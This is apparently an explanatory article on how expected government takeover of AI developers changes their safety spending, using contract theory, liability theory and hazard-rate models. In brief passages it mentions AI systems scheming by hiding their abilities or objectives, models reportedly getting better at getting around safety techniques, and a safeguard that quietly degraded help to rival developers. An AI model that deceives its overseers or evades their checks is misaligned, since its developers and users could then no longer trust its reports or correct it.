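# How the prospect of nationalization affects AI developers' safety spending

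## What counts as safety spending, and what kind of takeover might developers expect?

Nationalization is the transfer of a private company, or a whole industry, to the state. Governments have nationalized railways, coal mines, oil fields and banks. Since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, some American politicians and writers have proposed nationalizing the developers of frontier AI, the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, that build the most capable general-purpose systems. Most of the debate is about who should own the technology and collect the profits, but the prospect of nationalization can also change how much these companies spend now on keeping their systems from doing harm. Owners who expect to lose a company have less reason to pay for safety work that will produce results only after they have gone, but more reason to pay for it if they believe that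 visible care will prevent a takeover or win them better terms. No published study appears to have measured which effect is stronger.

### Five kinds of safety spending

Safety spending covers the money, staff time, computing power and delay that a developer accepts to reduce harm from its AI systems. Computing power and delay are included because much of the cost of safety work is not a direct payment. Processors that run safety tests for a week cannot train the next model that week, and a developer that delays a launch by a month loses a month of sales.

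The most familiar kind of safety spending goes to product safeguards. A developer trains a model to refuse certain requests, adds filters that catch dangerous questions and answers, and watches accounts for signs of misuse. OpenAI's internal rulebook for this, the Preparedness Framework, requires stronger controls on models that reach a high level of ability in hacking, in biology and chemistry, or in improving AI itself, according to *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an analysis in the policy journal The Cairo Review.

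Developers also spend on securing model weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026), a think tank's critique of a Senate draft, points out that a file small enough for a thumb drive can hold billions of dollars' worth of research. A company that keeps this file on isolated machines and gives few employees access to it protects its own property as well as protecting the public from theft by a hostile state.

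Testing and disclosure means checking a model for dangerous abilities, letting outsiders do the same, and reporting the results. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily give models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the US Commerce Department. In 2026 the department posted a page announcing that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined them, then took it down, a sign of how sensitive the arrangement was, according to The Cairo Review.

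Long-term alignment research studies how to get AI systems to act on the goals people intend and within the limits people set. Some researchers look for ways to detect what the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) calls scheming behaviour, in which a system deceives its designers by hiding its real abilities or objectives. The benefits of alignment research may be years away, and the work is largely non-contractible, meaning that nobody can specify and verify it well enough for a contract or a court to enforce it or put a price on it. An official can check whether a company employs fifty alignment researchers, but it is much harder to check whether they are working on the right problem.

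The remaining kind of safety spending is delaying a release or forgoing computing power. In 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the general public and gave it only to selected technology companies and organizations responsible for critical software, saying that its hacking abilities would be dangerous in the wrong hands. The cost was lost sales. How much of such restraint counts as safety spending is open to dispute. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, reports a common suspicion that AI companies' dire warnings serve to advertise the power of their products before a stock-market listing. If that were right, part of the cost would be marketing spending rather than safety spending.

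The five kinds of safety spending differ in who benefits from them. The private return is the share of the benefit that goes to the developer's owners, and the rest goes to customers, rival companies and the public. The five kinds also differ in whether officials can observe and credit the work. Work they can observe and credit, such as publishing a test report, is called visible safety work. Hidden safety work is everything else, such as quietly abandoning a training run because early results worried managers.

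### Forms of takeover

In a takeover, the state acquires ownership or decisive control of a developer by purchase, seizure or emergency order. The simplest form is full purchase, in which the state buys out every shareholder and runs the company itself. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders (2026) propose splitting each nationalized company in two. The product side would work like a national laboratory overseen by Congress, and the computing side would sell capacity much as a public water or power utility does. Under this arrangement, Congress and the agency's managers, not the former owners, would set the safety budget.

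Whether a partial government stake in a company amounts to a takeover depends on the stake's size and voting rights. The 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel that the US government acquired in 2025 falls well short of outright control. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 18 June 2026 goes much further. According to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a public fund would hold half the stock of the largest AI companies, and a seven-member commission would use the voting shares to block decisions it thought harmful to the public. A shareholder with half the votes and a mandate to use them has decisive control for most purposes, including whether to release a model.

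Under emergency direction of operations, the owners keep all their shares, but government officials tell the company what to do. Discussions of this form usually cite the Defense Production Act of 1950 as the legal basis. The act lets the president make companies fill government orders before those of other customers. President Biden used it more mildly in 2023, to make developers of powerful models report safety-test results and large computing clusters. The Cairo Review expects policymakers to consider priority measures like those in the act if a leading developer refuses a use that the state thinks vital.

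Soft nationalization is a stepwise growth of state control over a developer that stays privately owned. The idea emerged in AI policy writing in 2024, in response to forecasts that Washington would gather all frontier research into one state programme, like a new Manhattan Project. Its proponents thought such a project unlikely because private investors had put more than $1 trillion into the industry, several of the parent companies were worth more than $1 trillion each, and their AI laboratories were closely tied to the rest of the business. They also thought officials could get what they wanted without ownership. Officials could demand reports, set security rules, vet staff and restrict customers, adding measures as their worries grew and taking full ownership only as a last resort. Critics replied that the obstacles to a state project would look small to a government that had become seriously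 afraid of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The two sides disagree mainly about how frightened officials will become, which cannot be determined from past policy.

Writers use the term "soft nationalization" inconsistently. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies it to equity stakes and profit-sharing deals. The difference between such arrangements and step-by-step control matters for safety budgets. A government stake without votes takes part of the owners' profits but leaves decisions to managers, while step-by-step control can take over those decisions without taking any profits.

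### Trigger, hazard and compensation

A trigger is the event or finding that leads the state to take over, such as a model crossing a capability threshold, an accident or a war. The takeover hazard, written λ (lambda), is the annual rate at which people expect a takeover to occur, given that it has not yet happened. If λ stays constant, the chance that a developer is still in private hands after t years is e^(−λt). With λ at 0.05, or 5% a year, the chance is 78% after five years and 61% after ten. With λ at 0.20, it is 37% after five years. In practice, the hazard would be low in quiet periods and rise sharply when a trigger seemed near.

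Compensation, written C, is what the owners receive when the state takes over. If the company would be worth V to them in private hands, their uncompensated loss is V − C. If a hypothetical developer is worth $800 billion and its owners expect $600 billion in a takeover, their uncompensated loss is $200 billion. At a hazard of 5% a year, their expected loss is about $10 billion a year (0.05 × $200 billion). If they expected the full $800 billion, the expected loss would be zero however high the hazard. Investors may therefore worry less about a certain takeover with full compensation than about an unlikely one with little compensation.

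The 2026 proposals imply very different values of V − C. Senator Sanders would collect the public's half through a one-time tax payable in stock, so the owners would get nothing for it. If the remaining half kept its value, they would lose 50% of V. His office puts the fund's worth at $7 trillion, which implies that the AI businesses are worth about $14 trillion altogether. Schneier and Sanders also reject any golden parachute for investors, but they would nationalize only if the stock market had already turned against the companies. V would then be low, so even a takeover without payment would cost the owners little more than they had already lost. An unpaid takeover after a breakthrough in capability would cost them much more, because the company would be at its most valuable.

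Managers set budgets based on what they expect, so a takeover that never happens can still change safety spending. Suppose that in 2026 a developer's managers put λ at 10% a year and are considering a research project that will benefit the owners only in 2031. They would estimate a 39% chance that the state will have taken the company by then, and may cut the project for that reason. The research would then go undone even if the state left the company alone. A seizure that nobody expected would not have affected earlier budgets. Spending depends on the hazard that managers, investors and staff expect, which outsiders can only infer. The best available evidence is the public record of proposals and official actions.

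### How real the prospect is in late 2026

Nationalization appeared in federal bills before the current burst of interest. On 29 September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a Senate bill on AI risk evaluation. It would have the Energy Department test advanced models and draw up options for oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", in case superintelligence seemed likely to arise. *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, published by Senator Marsha Blackburn's office on 18 March 2026, announced a much broader draft with an Energy Department testing programme of the same name. The Foundation for American Innovation objects that this draft, too, would have the department study the nationalization of AI laboratories, and The Cairo Review quotes the phrase about "strategic measures"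 from it. The office's own summary, *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, describes the testing programme but doesn't mention nationalization. Both texts would require only a study of options, and neither would give anyone the power to seize a company, so they are weak evidence that a takeover is near, though they show that senators were willing to put the word in writing.

Proposals for public ownership became more concrete in June 2026. *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, by Senator Sanders, appeared in the New York Times, and within days President Trump raised a similar idea. He told reporters on 5 June that the government might take direct stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and spoke of making them "a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). He was still pursuing the idea on 22 June,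 according to Hale (2026), in *'It would make 'em rich'*. Sanders's bill appeared between those dates and would apply to every AI company with more than $200 million in annual sales (Fortune, 2026). His office says the bill would require companies with both AI and other businesses to separate them, so that the public would own half of the AI business only.

Some of the interest came from inside the industry. In early July the Financial Times reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was floating a plan for leading AI companies to give 5% of their equity to a US sovereign fund (relayed in Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). Moon does not give Altman's reasons, but giving up a modest stake could make sense for an owner who feared a larger demand. On the terms above, 5% of V is a tenth of what the Sanders bill would take.

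The executive order that Trump signed in June pointed towards government access to models more than government ownership of companies. The White House had pulled back an earlier version in late May. According to The Cairo Review, the final order lets developers of the most advanced models choose to give the government access for 30 days before release, with classified tests and protection for confidential information. It rules out requiring a licence or prior approval for release. But several AI executives reportedly believe that officials now expect early access as a matter of course, so the arrangement may be less voluntary in practice. When a bipartisan pair of House members published a draft AI bill days after the signing, Axios' *AI+ Government* noted that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies.

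On 30 October, Ackerman called for nationalization, likening AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. Schneier and Sanders had made a more conditional case in August, arguing that public laboratories could put usefulness ahead of profit and stop rival companies from duplicating costly training runs. The R Street Institute disagrees, arguing that officials who co-own AI systems would end up choosing which companies and technical approaches deserve support, and that competition would suffer. It prefers broad taxes and general regulation. These arguments about what governments should do affect λ only to the extent that they influence people who hold power or may soon hold it, and there is some sign of that. In October, Mueller (2026), in *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too*, found progressives already considering how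 to use state holdings in companies for their own ends, with an eye on the 2028 election. Developers therefore cannot assume that the prospect of nationalization will end with Trump's presidency.

The government's conduct outside AI is better evidence than its remarks of what kind of takeover developers might expect. By 1 December 2026, the second Trump administration had acquired stakes in 41 companies, from small mining firms to Intel, and CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reported that Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI developers use, could be next. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration had also considered taking over Spirit Airlines outright, but the parties reached no deal and the airline closed.

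Newly public documents from a shareholder lawsuit show how little choice a company may have. According to materials prepared for Intel's board, a Commerce Department lawyer warned the chief financial officer against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", and the officer heard that refusing would have consequences. Primack (2026), in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*, adds that the government's leverage came from grants that Intel was supposed to receive without giving up any shares. A developer estimating C should therefore consider that the state may set the price. But Trump regularly boasts about how much Intel's shares have risen since the deal, and owners may lose nothing overall if the government's support raises the value of their remaining shares.

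A developer planning its budget in December 2026 has reason to consider these hazards separately. The government could plausibly take a minority stake on terms it dictates, with Intel as the precedent. It has already begun to tighten its control over releases and security. Full nationalization looks unlikely. The Cairo Review judges that the United States is not close to it, partly because a direct takeover would raise questions of compensation, liability, intellectual property and constitutional law that nobody could resolve quickly.

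Chinese developers face a different prospect. Beijing can already steer them through registration rules, data rules, allocation of computing power and Party channels, so it has less need to seize them. It also has a reason not to, since a company might lose its best researchers under state ownership. The rest of the evidence on takeover proposals is mainly American.

### The staged path and four possible triggers

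The Cairo Review expects American government control of AI developers to grow in stages. In the first, visibility, developers report on their models, computing clusters and incidents, and let officials evaluate what they build. In the second, conditional permission, they give the government access to training runs, accept limits on who may use certain models, and give officials a say over risky abilities in hacking or biology. In the third, operational integration, they run classified projects, come to depend on defence contracts and let the government direct part of their computing capacity. The government would seriously consider outright nationalization only if these stages disappointed it, or after a crisis.

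Four triggers could speed up a government takeover. A model might cross a widely recognized threshold in hacking, biology, autonomous research or strategic planning. Officials might learn too late about a major training run or find that they could not evaluate it themselves. The armed forces might come to depend on frontier models and demand guaranteed access and the power to override the developer. A geopolitical shock, such as a Chinese breakthrough, might also speed things up. The list is one analyst's judgement and nobody has tested it against past takeovers, but it helps identify what a developer can affect.

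Of the possible triggers for a takeover, the one developers can influence most is the government losing sight of their work. Testing and disclosure keep officials informed, and officials won't be surprised by a large training run if the company reports it in advance.

Safety work has a partial and less certain effect on the capability trigger. Safeguards and secure weights reduce the harm that outsiders can do with a model, though they do not make it less capable. A developer can also slow down before reaching a threshold. But according to the same analysis, the trigger is stronger if the developer admits that general release would be unsafe, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Officials may also disagree with a developer that thinks its safeguards are good enough, as they did when they temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in 2026.

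The military's dependence on a developer has more to do with the developer's sales than with its safety work. A developer can limit military uses of its models, but refusing may itself provoke the state, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 began with such limits. Developers have almost no control over geopolitical shocks, though better security might prevent a rival state from making a breakthrough with stolen weights.

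The four do not include an accident, although one could easily be the crisis that ends the staged path early, and much safety work aims to prevent accidents. Suppose a developer puts the hazard λ at 5% a year and attributes two of those percentage points to accidents and loss of visibility. Perfect safety work would still leave a hazard of 3% a year from events the developer can do little about.

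## How much of the benefit of safety work do a developer's owners receive?

The prospect of a takeover can discourage safety spending only if the owners hoped to profit from that spending. Owners who care only about profit would not fund safety work that brings them nothing, even if their company were certain to stay private. Many people who write about AI policy think that owners receive little of the benefit. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), for instance, bases its advice to regulators partly on the assumption that developers' incentives do not match the public interest. Economic theory gives good reasons for that assumption, but some safety work is profitable for owners.

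### Quality that no contract can specify

A contract is incomplete when the parties cannot foresee and describe everything that will matter. The owner of an asset normally has the right to decide what happens in the situations the contract leaves out, which economists call the residual right of control. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart (1986) and Hart and John Moore (1990) built a theory of ownership on this idea. Owners can refuse other people the use of an asset, which puts them in a strong position to claim the gains from improving it, so they invest more in improvements than people who only work with it.

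Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, used the theory to ask when a government should run a service itself rather than pay a private company to do it. Their main example is prisons. The government signs a contract with a manager for a basic service at a fixed price. The manager can put effort e into cutting costs and effort i into improving quality. Cost cutting saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e), while quality work adds β(i) after its own costs. Both sides can see these efforts and their effects, but they are non-contractible, meaning the contract cannot reward or punish them.

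Society does best when c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i is as large as possible. At that point, the last dollar of effort on cost cutting saves a dollar net of the lost quality, so c′(e) − b′(e) = 1, and the last dollar of effort on quality adds a dollar of value, so β′(i) = 1.

A manager who owns the facility can cut costs without anyone's permission. Because the owner keeps all of the savings while the government bears all of the loss in quality, the owner keeps cutting until c′(e) = 1. The owner earns nothing from improving quality, however, unless the government agrees to pay more. If the two sides split the gain equally, the owner stops when ½β′(i) = 1, even though another dollar of effort would still add about two dollars' worth of quality. Private owners therefore cut costs too much and improve quality too little.

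A manager employed by the government needs approval for both kinds of change, so the two sides consider the damage to quality when they bargain over a cost cut. But the government can replace the manager and keep some of the benefit of the manager's ideas. If a fraction k of the gains depends on the manager staying, the manager receives k/2 of the gains and does too little of both kinds of change.

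As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that effort e saves 20√e million dollars, each dollar saved reduces the value of quality by 60 cents, effort i adds 20√i million dollars of quality, and k is 0.5.

| $ million | Effort on cutting costs | Costs saved | Quality lost | Effort on quality | Quality gained | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for society | 16 | 80 | 48 | 100 | 200 | 116 |
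| Private owner | 100 | 200 | 120 | 25 | 100 | 55 |
| Public manager | 1 | 20 | 12 | 6 | 50 | 51 |

Private ownership comes out slightly ahead here. If each dollar saved destroyed 70 cents' worth of quality instead of 60, public ownership would be better, with a net benefit of $48 million compared with $35 million under the private owner. Hart and colleagues prove more generally that private ownership is better when cost cutting does little damage, and that public ownership is better when the damage nearly cancels the savings and either quality improvements matter little or public employees have almost as much reason to make them as private owners do. Costs are always lower under private ownership, but quality can be higher or lower.

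An AI company could cut costs by shortening a round of tests or moving processors from alignment research to the next product. Its owners would keep the savings, as in the prison. But the theory may be too favorable to AI developers in two respects. It assumes a buyer who will pay for better quality, but nobody is in a position to pay a developer on behalf of everyone who would be safer, so the owners' share of the benefit could be far below half. Hart and colleagues also rule out cuts that destroy more value than they save, though they concede that such cuts are possible, as when a contractor fails to train prison guards. A developer would make such a cut if it saved a few million dollars by skipping a security review and lost its model weights to a hostile state as a result.

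Competition works in the opposite direction. If customers can judge quality and choose among many suppliers, a supplier that lets quality slip has to accept a lower price, and Hart and colleagues find that private owners then have exactly the right incentives. AI developers compete hard for business customers, who notice when a system leaks their data or deletes their files but are unlikely to notice that a model would behave dangerously in a situation that hasn't arisen yet.

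### Which AI safety work fits the theory

Some safety tasks are harder to contract for than others. Schuett and colleagues distinguish specific rules, such as requiring companies to test models for dangerous abilities under a set protocol, from broad principles, such as requiring that systems be safe and secure. They recommend starting mostly with principles, because many safety practices are immature and regulators know less than the companies do, but they think some requirements could already be rules. Hart and colleagues point out that any safety regulation can itself be read as an incomplete contract, so regulation doesn't avoid the problem of gaps.

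Security is the easiest safety work to write into a contract, because an auditor can check whether the model's weights are stored on isolated machines and who has access to them. Testing is harder to specify. An official can confirm that a company ran the required tests but will struggle to tell whether the testers tried hard to bring out the model's dangerous abilities.

Outsiders can judge many product safeguards by attacking a released model and counting how often the attacks succeed, but they may still depend on what the company tells them. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model had a safeguard that secretly made it less helpful to people building rival frontier systems. The company had disclosed this in a 319-page technical document, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on Anthropic's plans to go public. Researchers found the passage within hours,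 and about a day later Anthropic made the safeguard visible to users. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would have affected about 0.03% of traffic, as quoted in Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*. Without the document, users would have had great difficulty detecting it.

Long-term alignment research fits the theory best, and measuring its results may be getting harder. Anthropic tells investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result" (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). If the developer can't measure the quality of the work, a court or a regulator is unlikely to be able to. Outsiders can see some forms of restraint, such as a delayed release, but not others, such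 as an abandoned training run.

### Harm to outsiders and the limits of liability

Even perfectly verifiable safety work can bring a developer's owners little benefit, because most of the people it protects are neither owners nor customers. For example, Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes how defenders used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software, including open-source code that much of the internet runs on. Everyone who relies on that code is safer, but most of them pay Anthropic nothing.

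The same gap appears in what a company has to disclose. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the prospectus, which a company must publish before selling shares to the public, covers catastrophes and job losses only as possible costs to Anthropic. Chakravorti and Oxfam have compiled a register of 103 AI risks from court cases, investigations and other reports, recording who was harmed. Anthropic's filing leaves out many of these risks. Chakravorti's examples include a Polish doctor whose skills declined from relying on an algorithm and a Kenyan worker who had to label traumatic material, neither of whom had a stake in the companies that stood to profit.

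Liability law is supposed to make whoever causes such costs pay for them, but a court cannot collect more than that person or company has. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986), someone with $30,000 therefore treats an accident that brings $100,000 of liability exactly like one that brings $30,000. The paper also describes an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage. The utility may build the plant when it shouldn't, and may then spend too little on running it safely.

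Let x be the cost of care, p(x) the probability of an accident, L the loss it would cause and y the injurer's assets. The socially optimal level of care minimizes x + p(x)L. If y is smaller than L, a risk-neutral injurer who is strictly liable, meaning liable however careful they were, minimizes x + p(x)y and so takes too little care.

An alignment project that costs $50 million and lowers the probability of a $5 trillion accident by one in 10,000 is worth $500 million to society. To the owners of a company worth $1 trillion, it is worth at most $100 million in avoided liability, which still justifies the cost. To the owners of a company worth $10 billion, it is worth at most $1 million, so they would turn it down. Growth therefore reduces the judgment-proof problem but does not remove it. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion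 in May 2026, and it had $131 billion on hand by October, so its owners have far more to lose than those of a start-up. But the $100 million is an upper limit that assumes courts would hold the developer responsible for the whole loss. After an accident that killed most of humanity, nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit. The owners would die too, which gives them a personal reason for care, but their own deaths would be a tiny part of the total harm.

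The problem is milder under a negligence rule, which makes injurers pay only if they took less than due care. Meeting the standard frees them from all liability, so taking due care can be worthwhile even when the possible harm exceeds their assets. Applying this rule to AI would require courts to define due care. They could probably do so for the storage of model weights, but they would have much more trouble with alignment research, for the same reasons that make it hard to write into a contract.

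Insurance could help if insurers could check how careful a developer is and set the premium accordingly. Shavell expects this to work for safety devices that an insurer can verify cheaply, but not for behaviour such as how well a utility trains its nuclear plant operators, where being insured reduces the incentive to take care. AI developers may also be unable to buy enough cover. Nolan reports Anthropic's warning that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have the capacity for a catastrophic incident. Governments could also bar companies that are too poor to pay for the harm they might do. Shavell (2005) finds that a minimum asset requirement reduces excessive risk-taking but has drawbacks. Such a requirement would do little about frontier developers, which are among the richest companies in the world and still could not pay for the worst cases.

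### The returns that owners do receive

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best-known test of whether customers reward a developer for restraint. In February 2026, after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology. Anthropic lost a $200 million contract and told a court that billions of dollars of its 2026 revenue were at risk. But its valuation rose from $380 billion to $965 billion that spring. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* interprets the rise as a market reward for a public refusal, since many business customers want a supplier they can trust.

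The timing fits that interpretation but doesn't establish it. Anthropic was releasing stronger models in the same months, which gave investors reason to pay more for the company whatever they thought of the dispute. Later results suggest that customers care a lot about how good the models are. Revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter, 45% more than in the second. Mowshowitz considers this slow growth for the company and blames it partly on models that people disliked and on a strong competitor. A lost contract worth about 1% of one quarter's revenue would be hard to see in such figures. The damage may also be spread among other buyers. Anthropic says in the prospectus that the dispute could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases, or to demand extra protection in their contracts.

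Some safety measures reduce customers' trust. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all usage data for 30 days, even data from businesses whose data it had promised not to keep. The company said it needed the data to prevent jailbreaks, techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. Mowshowitz lists data retention among the reasons for the weak quarter.

A developer can restrict a model's release without losing all the business the model could bring. Mythos was kept off the open market, but by June roughly 200 vetted organizations in more than 15 countries had access to it, and getting it early was part of the appeal for them.

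Safety work may bring owners a more dependable return by helping the company recruit. Stratechery argues that Anthropic's reputation for safety lets it offer researchers the chance to build very powerful AI while feeling responsible about it, and that OpenAI has lost large numbers of staff to Anthropic in particular. This is a commentator's judgement, given without figures, and researchers also move for money, computing power and colleagues. If it's right, the owners benefit directly, because a few people can greatly improve a frontier model. The benefit also depends on what researchers believe about the company. They know more than customers do about how it makes decisions, so hidden safety work may influence them more.

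Safety work should also benefit owners by reducing the company's liability, at least where courts apply a negligence rule. But a company that talks openly about danger gives evidence to people who might sue it. Anthropic warns investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation", as Chakravorti notes. The added legal risk of announcing a problem, rather than fixing it quietly, reduces the owners' return on testing and disclosure.

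The potential return from avoiding a shutdown became clearer on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all customers. The government appears to have acted on a report from Amazon about a jailbreak. No figure for the lost revenue is public. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $180 million a day, so a ten-day suspension of models that brought in a quarter of its sales would cost roughly $460 million. Owners would pay for safeguards that reliably prevented a loss of that size.

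It is less clear whether stronger safeguards would have prevented this order. Anthropic said that the demonstration it had seen found only minor, known flaws, that other public models could find them without a jailbreak, and that some narrow jailbreaks are inevitable. The White House called the jailbreak very serious but kept its evidence classified. If officials act on any jailbreak, however minor, a developer could double its spending on safeguards and still face another order.

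### What developers spend and what investors reward

In July 2023 OpenAI made the clearest commitment of resources to safety by a leading developer, but did not keep it. It promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team working on how to control superintelligence. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that month that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for processors and had never provided the promised share. Alignment research of this kind was hidden safety work because outsiders could not check the allocation until people left and talked.

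No leading developer appears to publish the share of its staff, money or computing power that goes to safety. The figure would be hard to define, because research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, and any division of its cost between safety and sales would be arbitrary. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company keeps its safety and interpretability research in-house because the work has both public benefit and "for-profit value". (Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model when it produces an answer.) Anthropic's statement is direct evidence that safety work brings the owners some benefit, though the company made it eight days before its prospectus came out and had an obvious interest in reassuring investors.

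In the same announcement, Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, if stockholders approve, with another 2% possible for each 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. At the May valuation, 5% would be worth about $48 billion. The fund may spend little of that on safety, since Anthropic's examples of possible uses include donations to charities and help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts.

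Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, states on its first pages that the company must balance investors' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. Its directors can therefore spend more on safety than the owners would recoup. The safety-related costs that commentators have drawn from the document are possible losses, such as lawsuits and uninsurable accidents. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports another, a hostile political reaction to the company's views. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to bear real costs for safety, to sound like a normal company. If so, its managers or their bankers expect some investors to see safety spending as a drawback.

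*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* concludes that investors ignored Anthropic's grade for risk management because no sale or contract depended on it. SaferAI, which rates how well AI developers manage risk, cut the company's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024, after Anthropic replaced numerical thresholds in its safety policy with looser descriptions, and to 1.7 a year later. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it published the policy in September 2023, and its value rose by more than $900 billion after the first cut.

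That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence comes from one company during an extraordinary boom. Investors might have paid even more for Anthropic if its grade had been better. They might also have thought the grade measured the wording of a policy and was weak evidence of the company's conduct. A better test would compare several developers or measure how share prices move on the day a grade changes. The second method will become possible for Anthropic once its shares trade publicly.

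Investors have a clear financial reason to dislike one kind of safety spending, slowing down. PitchBook, a company that analyses private investments, calculated that Anthropic's $965 billion valuation makes sense only if its revenue reaches between $345 billion and $450 billion in 2030. Anthropic has also committed to about $800 billion of computing costs, by Mowshowitz's count. If those fell due evenly over ten years, leaving a tenth of the capacity idle for a month would waste about $670 million. Anthropic tells investors that it will fall behind its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI, and it doesn't plan to slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. A pause would cost its owners billions of dollars, while most of the benefit would go to people who own none of its shares.

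## When does an expected takeover cut safety spending?

Some safety work earns money for a developer's owners, and a takeover would end those earnings. The effect on spending is easiest to work out when the takeover hazard λ doesn't depend on what the developer does. For example, a war or a rival country's breakthrough could lead the state to take over however careful the developer had been.

### The value of a dollar of safety work

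Suppose a developer spends a dollar on safety work that brings its owners b dollars a year at first. The work becomes obsolete at rate δ (delta), so after t years a fraction e^(−δt) of it is still in use. The owners discount future money at rate r. If the state takes over, the benefits stop and the owners receive κ (kappa) dollars for each dollar's worth of work still in use on that day.

After t years the company is still private with probability e^(−λt). While it is, each dollar's worth of work still in use earns the owners b a year and carries a chance of λ a year of turning into a payment of κ. The expected income is therefore b + λκ, and its present value shrinks at the combined rate r + δ + λ. Adding up all future years gives

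value = ∫₀^∞ (b + λκ) e^(−(r + δ + λ)t) dt = (b + λκ)/(r + δ + λ).

With no threat, λ is zero and the value is b/(r + δ). The threat lowers the value if (b + λκ)/(r + δ + λ) is less than b/(r + δ), which simplifies to κ < b/(r + δ). So the owners lose if the state would pay less for the work than it is worth to them in a company certain to stay private. The hazard affects only the size of the loss, not whether there is one.

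If b = 0.30, r = 0.10 and δ = 0.20, the dollar of work is worth 0.30/0.30 = $1.00 without a takeover threat, so the owners just break even. With a takeover hazard of 30% a year and no compensation, it is worth 0.30/0.60 = $0.50. If the state would pay a full dollar for each dollar's worth of work still in use, the value is (0.30 + 0.30)/0.60 = $1.00, the same as without the threat. A hazard of 30% a year would fit a country on the brink of an emergency. At 5% a year, the uncompensated value is $0.86.

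When κ is zero, the hazard has the same effect as a higher discount rate. Owners who want a 10% return and see a 5% hazard judge safety work as if they wanted 15%. *Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources* (Bohn and Deacon, 1997) derives the same result for any investment that the state or anyone else might confiscate. It also finds that investment rates across countries vary strongly with political conditions that make ownership insecure, such as political violence.

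A developer that cares only about profit funds safety work until the last dollar spent is worth a dollar to it. In the example, it stops when b has fallen to 0.30. Under an uncompensated 30% hazard, it stops at 0.60 and drops the projects with b between 0.30 and 0.60. The size of the cut depends on how quickly b falls as the budget grows. If doubling the budget halves b, the 30% hazard cuts the budget by half. If b falls more slowly, in inverse proportion to the square root of the budget, the cut is three-quarters. A 5% hazard cuts the budget by 14% in the first case and 27% in the second.

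### Lasting work loses the most

Without compensation, the threat of takeover reduces the value of safety work by a fraction λ/(r + δ + λ). This fraction is larger when δ is small, because lasting work earns much of its return in years when the state may already own the company. The table keeps r at 0.10 and κ at zero.

| Obsolescence rate δ | Average useful life | Value lost at a 5% hazard | Value lost at a 30% hazard |
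|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unlimited | 33% | 75% |
| 0.20 | 5 years | 14% | 50% |
| 1 | 1 year | 4% | 21% |
| 2 | 6 months | 2% | 12.5% |

A filter against one family of jailbreaks might last six months before attackers find a way around it. Most of its return comes before a takeover is likely, so even a 30% takeover hazard reduces its value to the owners by only an eighth. The same hazard would remove three-quarters of the value of a method of detecting deception that worked on every later model.

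Research that takes years to finish loses even more value, since the state may take over before the work yields any return. If a project with a five-year useful life first needs five years of work, a 5% hazard removes 33% of its value instead of 14%, and a 30% hazard removes 89%.

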